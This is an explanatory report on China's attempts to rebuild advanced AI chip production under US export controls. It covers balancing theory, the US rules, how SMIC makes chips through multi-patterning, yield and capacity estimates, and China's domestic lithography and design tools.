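# China's Effort to Rebuild AI Computing Power under US Export Controls

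## What internal balancing is, and what the US controls cut off

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make the chips. In December 2024 it also restricted sales of the fast memory the chips need. China has responded by expanding its own chip industry. Chinese companies have also stockpiled foreign parts, bought smuggled chips, rented computing power in other countries and found ways to train models with less computing power. Scholars of international relations call a state's effort to offset a stronger rival by building up its own capabilities "internal balancing".

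Both governments treat computing power as part of national strength. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips working together, according to the research group Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export rules, justified its controls on military grounds. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the founding text of the current regime, lists weapons design, battlefield planning and surveillance of citizens among China's uses for advanced chips and supercomputers. It also cites China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

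### Internal and external balancing

The distinction between internal and external balancing comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism. Waltz starts from the fact that states have no higher authority to protect them, so a state must see to its own safety when a rival grows stronger. Internal efforts increase its economic capability and military strength, or develop what Waltz calls "clever strategies". External efforts strengthen its alliance or weaken the opposing one.

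Waltz's immediate successors wrote mostly about alliances. But Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, argued that over two centuries great powers have typically avoided alliances and have consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. In a 2018 exchange of letters between Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues, Rosato and Parent defined internal balancing narrowly, as arming in response to the arming of others and imitating competitors' successful military practices. Both are forms of self-help, whereas an alliance relies on other states. By their count, great powers reacted promptly to rivals' buildups and innovations about 80 percent of the time between 1816 and 1990. They found only six clear cases of external balancing, or forming alliances, five of them in wartime.

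That makes China's reaction to the controls unsurprising, but it is weak evidence about whether the reaction will work. The 80 percent measures how often states responded, not how often they caught up or how long that took. The cases are also about armies and weapons, while an AI chip is a commercial product with military uses. And China depends on the leader's own partners for the tools it needs to imitate the leader, a problem the definition leaves out.

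The same problem limits China's options for external balancing. The firms that make what China lacks are mainly in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, all of which depend on the United States for part of their security. China can try to weaken that coalition, which is external balancing by Waltz's definition, but it has no ally that can supply the missing machines.

### Building, storing, evading, economising

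China's responses fall into four kinds. *Building* means making at home what foreign suppliers no longer sell to China. *Storing* means buying foreign parts before a rule takes effect and using them up afterwards. *Evading* means obtaining restricted computing power despite the rules, by smuggling chips in or renting them in data centres abroad. The term is slightly unfair to those who rent, since US rules generally permit renting abroad, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Economising* means getting more work out of fewer or weaker chips, through more efficient models and better software.

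Only building is internal balancing in the strict sense. Stockpiles run down, and smuggled chips add computing power without improving China's ability to make its own. Economising is harder to classify, since it is home-grown and Waltz's "clever strategies" might cover it. But it is neither arming nor imitation, and once a Chinese laboratory publishes an efficient method, American laboratories can apply it to a larger stock of chips. Storing, evading and economising keep Chinese AI developers working while Chinese chipmakers gain experience.

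Other writers classify responses to the controls differently. A 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, describes "design-out" and "design-around" responses alongside circumvention. Stockpiles, which are important here, have no obvious place in that scheme. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) emphasizes compute-efficient models and software, along with export-compliant hardware, meaning chips that foreign firms make less powerful so that the rules allow their sale. Buying these chips is ordinary trade and fits none of the four kinds, though it gives China time in much the same way.

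Two complications affect the rest of this report. First, a single product can combine storing and building. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, in China, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea inside it. Counting such chips as Chinese output treats stored foreign parts as something China built. Second, China was building before the United States cut it off. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024) dates the state's main chip fund to 2014, five years before the United States acted against Huawei. It describes Beijing redoubling an existing programme after October 2022, so only part of what China has built since then is a response to the controls.

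### How an AI chip is made

What buyers call a chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, and it passes through many hands in several countries.

Engineers first design the chip's circuit, using specialised software that comes mostly from American companies. Nvidia, also American, dominates the design of AI chips, and its H100 has 80 billion transistors.

The next step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features in one exposure. ASML has kept its most advanced machines from China since 2019, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Chinese factories own older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They can print finer lines with these by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures, but this takes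 longer and creates more chances for error.

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, runs the lithography machines and hundreds of other steps, and ends up with logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC of Taiwan leads the world at this, and SMIC leads in China. Foundries improve in generations, or process nodes, each of which fits more transistors into a square millimetre. A designer stuck on an old node can ask for a bigger die instead, but only up to about 850 square millimetres, and big dies fail more often. Defects land on the wafer more or less at random, so yield, the share of dies that work, falls exponentially with area. In the simplest model

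yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. If 70 percent of dies of some size work, then only 49 percent of dies twice that size will. A less mature process has a higher D, which pushes a designer towards small dies at just the moment when large ones would help most.

A logic die can process data only as fast as memory supplies it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up that supply by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the logic die. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM, followed by the American company Micron. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

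Packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks. They sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries data between them over thousands of tiny connections. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a process called CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way, and if the joining fails, all of them may be wasted.

Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then assemble the chips into servers, mounting them in racks and wiring them together, because no single chip can hold or train a frontier model. Chips that share the fastest network form a scale-up domain, which can work almost as one machine. Nvidia, which leads in these systems, puts 72 chips in a domain, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 weaker ones.

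The last layer is software, which turns a model into instructions that run efficiently on this hardware. Nvidia's CUDA is the standard. Huawei released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI judges that it is still years behind CUDA.

American companies dominate the two ends of the process, design and software, along with the systems that Nvidia builds around its chips. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies dominate the stages in between. The US government can still restrict their exports, because their factories and machines rely on American tools, parts and software. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made outside the United States if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software. Where the rule doesn't apply, Washington has to persuade allied governments to write their own.

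### The sequence of US rules

The controls began with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) placed the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates, in 26 destinations, on a list of restricted buyers. To justify this, it mainly cited a US indictment that accused Huawei of illegally supplying American goods and services to Iran. From 16 May 2019, anyone selling them an item subject to US export rules needed a licence, and the Bureau would presume against granting one. In August the Bureau added 46 more affiliates.

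The phrase "subject to US export rules" left a large gap. Logic dies that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's design were mostly not subject to those rules, and Huawei kept buying them. Commerce closed the gap in 2020 with a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei.

In October 2022 US controls shifted from targeting a company to targeting a technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security created one control category for high-performance chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090, and required a licence to send either to anybody in China. It also controlled more chipmaking equipment, restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers, and extended the foreign direct product rules to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. "U.S. persons" now needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, so the controls covered labour as well as goods. Most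 licence applications faced a presumption of denial, but factories in China with owners from the United States or certain friendly countries got case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment.

The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it combined a high arithmetic rate with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800, which matched the banned A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed for AI work. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and set limits on a chip's total arithmetic rate and its rate per square millimetre of silicon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes both this rule and the December 2024 rule as closing loopholes and tightening limits on chipmaking tools.

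| Date | Rule | What it closed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Entity List entry for Huawei | Unlicensed sales to Huawei of goods subject to US export rules | Most chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei; sales to other Chinese companies |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Foreign-made chips for Huawei that depended on US tools or software | AI chips for other Chinese companies |
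| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking | A100 and H100 chips; US tools and US persons' help for advanced factories | A800 and H800 chips; many Dutch and Japanese tools; HBM |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds and longer tool lists | A800 and H800 chips; more tools; sales through more third countries | The H20, a weaker Nvidia chip; HBM; renting chips abroad |
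| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools | HBM sold on its own; more tools; sales to 140 newly listed organisations | HBM already in Chinese hands; HBM inside permitted chips; the H20; renting chips abroad |

Commerce took about a year to close each of the main gaps, and longer for memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule. A different kind of gap applies to every row. The controls depend on somebody being able to check where a chip goes after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted customer from using it over the internet. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

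The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. Commerce required licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented that July. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a January 2026 rule opened the more powerful H200 to case-by-case review.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in power that a simple count of them is not very informative. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic rate. Epoch AI measures that rate in dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and "dense" means that the rate excludes the doubling that manufacturers often advertise for chips that can skip zeros.

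The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, peaks at 1,000 trillion:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.5

A shipment of 100,000 Ascend 950s thus counts as about 50,000 H100e. The conversion is appealing mainly because it is easy and uses a figure that manufacturers publish, but it ignores nearly everything else about the chip.

The most serious omission is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and the logic die. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic silicon, so both score 0.5, but one moves 1.6 terabytes per second and the other moves 4.

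Nvidia's H20 shows how misleading the score can be. Nvidia designed the chip for China to fit under the October 2023 limits, and cut its arithmetic to 296 trillion operations per second, 0.15 of an H100's. But the limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Which chip is better depends on the job. A chip runs a language model in two stages. In prefill, it reads the user's input, and in decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

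To write one token, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. At peak rates, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds for the fetching and half a millisecond for the arithmetic, while the H100 needs 21 milliseconds and less than a tenth of a millisecond. With one user, the H20 is therefore about a fifth faster, even though it scores 0.15 to the H100's 1. One fetch can serve many users, but the arithmetic grows with each, so the H100 becomes faster at around 45 simultaneous users on these idealised numbers, which ignore the memory that long conversations take up. In prefill, the H100 is faster even with one user, processing an input of 10,000 tokens in 0.7 seconds, against 4.7 for the H20.

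Chinese buyers seem to have understood this. Before the April 2025 licence rule, they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $82,000 each. Actual H100s in the smuggling cases in the same study were valued at about $25,000 each before the black-market markup. Buyers paid some of that premium because they had no legal alternative. But H20s would have been a very bad purchase for customers who cared only about arithmetic performance. The purchases make more sense if buyers wanted memory bandwidth and Nvidia's software.

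The unit also excludes networking. The H800 counts as 1.0, the same as the H100, even though its slowed links would leave more chips waiting for data in a large training run. The comparison also depends on the number format. The Ascend 950 can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 doesn't support. For a model that tolerates this lower precision, the two chips' peak rates are about equal.

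Software can matter more than all of these factors. Epoch AI reports that, on identical hardware, the choice of program for running a model can change the performance users get by more than a factor of ten. Software is a weakness for Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI thinks they probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalent score implies.

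## How SMIC makes advanced chips without the best lithography machines

SMIC makes its most advanced chips by multi-patterning on DUV machines, most of which come from ASML. The chips' transistor density is roughly that of N6, a process TSMC has offered since 2020. Multi-patterning takes extra time and wastes silicon, and the waste is much worse for AI chips than for phone chips.

### Printing lines finer than the light allows

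The limit comes from the wavelength of the light. The finest repeating pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is given by

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is about the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory controls the process, and for dense lines in a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

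The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. These immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. If k is 0.28, which is difficult to achieve, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm, so the pitch is about 80 nm. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print less than half that pitch in one exposure.

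The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's flagship phone of late 2025, and found that SMIC's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). ("7 nm" is a marketing label and doesn't measure any part of the chip.) Most of the chip's upper wiring has a pitch of 80 nm or more, which a single exposure can print. Several layers below that have pitches of about 40 nm, and the lowest wires and the transistors have pitches of about 32 nm.

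To get from 80 nm to 40 nm, a factory can use self-aligned double patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching tool turns them into ridges in a sacrificial layer.
2. A deposition tool coats the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of every ridge.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was, so there are twice as many lines at half the pitch, and they serve as the stencil for the layer below.

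Quadruple patterning repeats the last three steps, using the thin walls as the new ridges. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors, the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current, by printing lines at a pitch of 128 nm and then using quadruple patterning to reduce the pitch to 32 nm.

This produces only long parallel lines. Circuits need lines that start and stop, so the factory has to expose the wafer again, often more than once, to cut them. Factories can also split a pattern across several masks, printing one set of lines in the gaps left by another.

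Each added exposure slows production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), ASML's current top immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three exposures, the machine completes that layer on only 110 wafers an hour, and each exposure also requires its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring.

The exposures also have to line up. That ASML machine aligns one pattern with another to within 2.5 nm. If two masks are each off by that much, independently, the typical error between them is √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 nm. SMIC's finest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, with gaps of about 10 nm between them, so the error would take up a third of a gap. SMIC's machines are older and presumably align less accurately.

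Finally, each additional patterning step roughens the lines and exposes the wafer to more defects, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. The resulting losses compound, so if each of twenty extra steps ruined half a percent of the dies, about 90 percent would survive (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90).

TSMC used the same approach before SMIC did. It began making 7 nm chips in 2018 with immersion DUV machines and moved to EUV when it could. Keeping EUV machines out of China therefore could not stop SMIC from reaching 7 nm, but it makes every step beyond that harder.

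### From N+1 to N+4

SMIC says little about its advanced processes, which outsiders know as N+1, N+2 and N+3. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories that buy products, take out the chips and measure them.

The Canadian firm TechInsights identified the first 7 nm-class SMIC chip in 2022. SMIC had moved from 14 nm to 7 nm in only two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough*. It was faster partly because it was following companies that had already made such chips. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at both TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. The next process, N+2, is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

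N+2 became famous in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and had been selling flagship phones with Qualcomm processors limited to 4G. Huawei used N+2 for two more generations of phone chips. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reported that the Kirin 9030 used a new process, N+3, which was denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

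Ahmad and Wagner measured the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, using a standard weighted average of two common circuit elements. By the same method, a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process came to 107.7 million. But N6 is several generations old. Nvidia's newest chips use TSMC's N3P, which Epoch AI puts at 224 million, about twice the density of N+3.

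| Process | Example of a chip | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000S (2023) | about 93 | Calculated from the shrink between N+2 and N+3 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030 (2025) | 113 | Ahmad and Wagner's measurement |
| SMIC N+4 | None yet | about 138 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| TSMC N6 | MediaTek Helio G99 | 108 | Ahmad and Wagner's measurement |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 224 | Epoch AI's estimate |

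Designers lay out logic in rows of small standard cells. The density figure for N+2 follows from the height of these cells and the distance between transistor gates, because density is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (cell height × gate distance). Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC cut the cell height from 252 to 228 nm and the gate distance from about 63 to 57 nm, which makes N+3 about 22 percent denser.

SMIC achieved part of its transistor density by means other than finer lithography. It uses only two fins per transistor, places electrical contacts directly on top of the active part of the transistor, and leaves less empty space between neighbouring cells. The laboratories disagree about how much the transistors themselves shrank. According to Fudzilla's account of the TechInsights analysis, their size barely changed and most of the gain came from the wiring, whereas Ahmad and Wagner found that the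 distance between gates shrank by nearly 10 percent. Ahmad and Wagner published their measurements, so their finding is easier to check. The disagreement doesn't affect the comparison with TSMC.

Density also makes SMIC's process look somewhat better than it is. The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core performs 20 percent better on whole-number calculations and draws 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and the rest from SMIC's process. Power efficiency matters for data centres, where electricity is a large cost.

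N+4 has not appeared in any product. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 138 million transistors per square millimeter by making the cells shorter and placing the gates closer together, but another wiring layer would then need quadruple instead of double patterning. They expect this step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI also expects density to rise by about 20 percent, and thinks Huawei's AI chips will probably move to N+4 in late 2028. By then TSMC should be making a 1.6 nm-class process, so its density would still be about twice SMIC's. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. Huawei hopes to get past this limit by stacking logic dies.

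### Why large dies suffer most

Applying the yield model e^(−D × A) to SMIC's dies shows how steep the penalty for size is. Suppose that 70 percent of phone dies work, and that each has an area of 137 mm², about the size of the Kirin 9030. The defect density D is then

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

An AI die of 800 mm² from the same production line would yield

e^(−0.26 × 8) ≈ 0.12

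or about 12 percent. The table applies this defect density to four sizes of die on a standard 300 mm wafer, allowing for the partial dies lost at the round edge.

| Die area | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 70% | about 320 | 44,000 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 35% | about 50 | 20,000 mm² |
| 665 mm² | 18% | about 14 | 9,400 mm² |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 8 | 6,500 mm² |

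The two middle rows are close to real Huawei products. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the two dies to about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. On these numbers, the smaller dies give Huawei more than twice as much working silicon per wafer, but each chip has less silicon unless Huawei packages more dies together.

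The 70 percent yield is an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but one outside estimate suggests it is roughly right. Morgan Stanley analysts expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to be 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which took the figure from an extract on social media. If that figure is for 665 mm² dies, D is about 0.18 per cm², and the model gives yields of 78 percent for the phone die and 23 percent for an 800 mm² die.

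The model probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on the same die and leave its neighbours intact. AI chips also have many identical cores, so manufacturers can switch off the defective ones and still sell the chip. Nvidia sells its standard H100 with 132 of 144 cores enabled. But TSMC benefits from both effects too, and N+3 may be hard to improve. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expects N+3 to face significant yield challenges because SMIC has pushed DUV multi-patterning so far in the wiring.

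### How many wafers, and how long they take

The most widely used capacity figures come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report. It estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction and equipment purchases at Chinese chip factories, calls these numbers conservative.

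Other figures are much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a goal of raising 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. The same article puts 2025 capacity for everything at 22 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, which is hard to reconcile with 45,000 at 7 nm and below alone. True capacity could plausibly be half of what SemiAnalysis estimates.

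This uncertainty matters less for AI chips than it seems to. If a wafer gives 50 working dies of 400 mm², as in the table, and each chip needs two, a million chips a year take 40,000 wafers, or about 3,300 a month. This is 6 percent of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for 2026 and 17 percent of the implied 20,000. Patel and colleagues also conclude that memory has replaced SMIC as the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips.

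SMIC still has to divide its wafers among many customers. Patel and colleagues explain that small phone processors are a better business while yields are poor, so AI chips have received a fairly small share. Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 was 7,000 wafers a month, mostly for Ascend chips. Demand has since grown. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports for the state-run *Global Times* that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its factories nearly full. Most of SMIC's business is in older kinds of chips, so this is only indirect evidence about its advanced lines.

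According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government is also making SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. If Hua Hong can make the processes work, controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less.

SMIC is slow as well as wasteful. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend 910C takes eight months to make, which 3DTested breaks into six months in the wafer factory and two for packaging and assembly. Tom's Hardware compares the full eight months with about three for similar processes at TSMC, but six against three is probably the fairer comparison, because TSMC's figure seems to cover only the wafer factory.

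Multi-patterning explains part of the difference, since it adds steps and makes wafers queue repeatedly for the same machines. A longer cycle ties up more wafers, though it does not by itself reduce the number a factory finishes each month. A factory that starts 60,000 wafers a month and takes six months to finish each one has 360,000 in progress, twice as many as with a three-month cycle. Engineers also learn more slowly, because they must wait up to half a year to see how a change to an early step affects finished chips. Capacity that SMIC adds in autumn 2026 will not produce finished AI chips until summer 2027.

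### Imported machines and Chinese replacements

SMIC can make advanced chips largely because it bought machines before governments stopped the sales. According to 3DTested, it developed its 7 nm-class processes with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled ASML machines rather than domestic breakthroughs.

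Chinese companies had time to stockpile equipment. Patel and colleagues note that when Washington tightens its rules, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or never, and Chinese buyers rush to order years' worth of equipment before they do. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The NXT:1980Di, which China can still import under Dutch licensing, can do 7 nm-class work.

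These machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so SMIC still depends on their suppliers. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, and servicing the ones they already own. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese factories were preparing for it by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. A servicing ban would probably hurt SMIC sooner than another sales ban, because SMIC makes all its advanced chips on machines it already has.

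China's toolmakers have done well outside lithography. Domestic equipment accounted for 35 percent of Chinese chip factories' purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share passed 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition tools, which multi-patterning uses most heavily after lithography tools. In lithography it was only 18 percent, and most of that was for older chips and packaging. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology finds the same pattern in data for 2019 to 2024, when Chinese firms gained eight percentage points of market share in both dry etching tools and the tools that polish wafers flat.

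Naura, based in Beijing, has become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close ties to Huawei, showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei created SiCarrier to copy foreign tools.

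The government has guaranteed these companies customers. Since the end of 2025, factories that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The rule should help toolmakers improve, since their machines need time on real production lines, but it may leave chipmakers with worse tools in the meantime. A factory can still meet the quota while importing all of its lithography machines.

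In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC, the head of Naura and two other executives described China's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for consolidation.

The weakness is most visible in lithography. SMEE, a state-backed company, has been trying to become China's ASML since it was founded in Shanghai in 2002. The best machine it sells is a 90 nm-class "dry" model, meaning one without the water film. Ma reports that in November 2026 SMEE said several of its dry machines had run for long periods at leading Chinese factories and had contributed to a total output of more than 10 million wafers. That claim seems at odds with the AI Futures Project's finding that SMEE had sold hardly any of its 90 nm machines. Even if the claim is right, dry machines could take over only the coarser layers of an advanced chip. SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023 but has never deployed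 it.

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group is more promising. The state-owned company has absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported in July 2026 that a Shanghai company was manufacturing immersion DUV machines, and Reuters identified it as Aishengna the next day. The planned output was small for "mass production", at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers each year. The first machines were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing.

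The Aishengna machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm through multi-patterning. Nobody has published its speed or alignment accuracy, which determine whether multi-patterning is practical. Many of its critical parts come from Japan, and delays at Japanese suppliers have limited output. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a related machine, the leading one from Huawei's network of suppliers, uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. Machines with foreign lenses can still print chips, but China cannot build many of these machines without a continuing supply of lenses.

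Forecasts for domestic DUV differ by several years, partly because they predict different milestones. The bank UBS expects China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese machines will make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale. It starts from the date of the Chinese prototype, adds the time ASML needed to get from comparable machines to that point, and arrives at 2033 to 2036. A second calculation, based on the history of the whole industry, gives 2032 to 2038. Both calculations predate the news about Aishengna, but five test machines with imported parts are not a strong reason to change the forecast much.

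### Designing chips without American software

Chip designers face a similar problem because they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, chiefly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, to place a modern processor's billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check that the result will work. The United States has restricted software for designing the most advanced chips since 2022. In 2025 it added much broader restrictions, then lifted those less than two months later as part of a trade deal over rare earths. Huawei did not benefit because it remains on the Entity List.

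Huawei has nevertheless designed at least four generations of phone processors for SMIC's processes since losing access. Ahmad and Wagner take this as proof that it has working design tools of its own. They also found that the Kirin 9030 seems to use a single set of standard cells throughout, which may be a sign of the tools' limits. TSMC gives N6 customers one set for density and another for speed, and designers mix them on the same chip. Ahmad and Wagner think the likely reasons for the single set are SMIC's small customer base and the narrower range of Chinese design software.

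In November 2026 Huawei and the Chinese software firm Phlexing presented a set of chip design tools called Tao EDA, which they had tried on a real chip project. 凤凰网科技's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026) describes two core programs. GloryEX calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the chip's wiring, which engineers need to predict signal speed. GloryBolt checks whether every part of the chip will receive stable power. The main advance was connecting these with other Chinese programs so that a design can pass from one to the next. The two companies added 27 functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan 30 more for 2027.

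This covers only part of what Synopsys and Cadence sell, and one successful project is little evidence of how well the tools would serve companies without Huawei's engineers. *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) cites analysts who warned that breaking American dominance would be far from easy. Still, China has come further in design software than in lithography, because software needs no precision lenses and a company that designs its own chips and chooses the factory can tailor its tools to a single manufacturing process.

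### The EUV programme

An EUV machine would let SMIC drop much of its multi-patterning. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had completed a prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, and that it filled nearly an entire factory floor. The team relied on former ASML employees and used parts from older ASML machines, which it could buy second-hand. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the wider programme, with Huawei coordinating.

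The prototype generates EUV light, which is an achievement, but it is still far from making chips. In ASML's machines, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so extremely smooth mirrors have to guide it through a vacuum onto the wafer. Copying Western suppliers' optical systems remained a major difficulty, according to Daily Sabah's version of the Reuters report. In August 2026 the machine had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware, and in September TrendForce wrote that it had still not produced a working chip.

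News from October 2026 didn't change this situation. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt light source and claimed that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts, so a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long to give a wafer the same dose of light. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, which would take about six times as long as ASML's.

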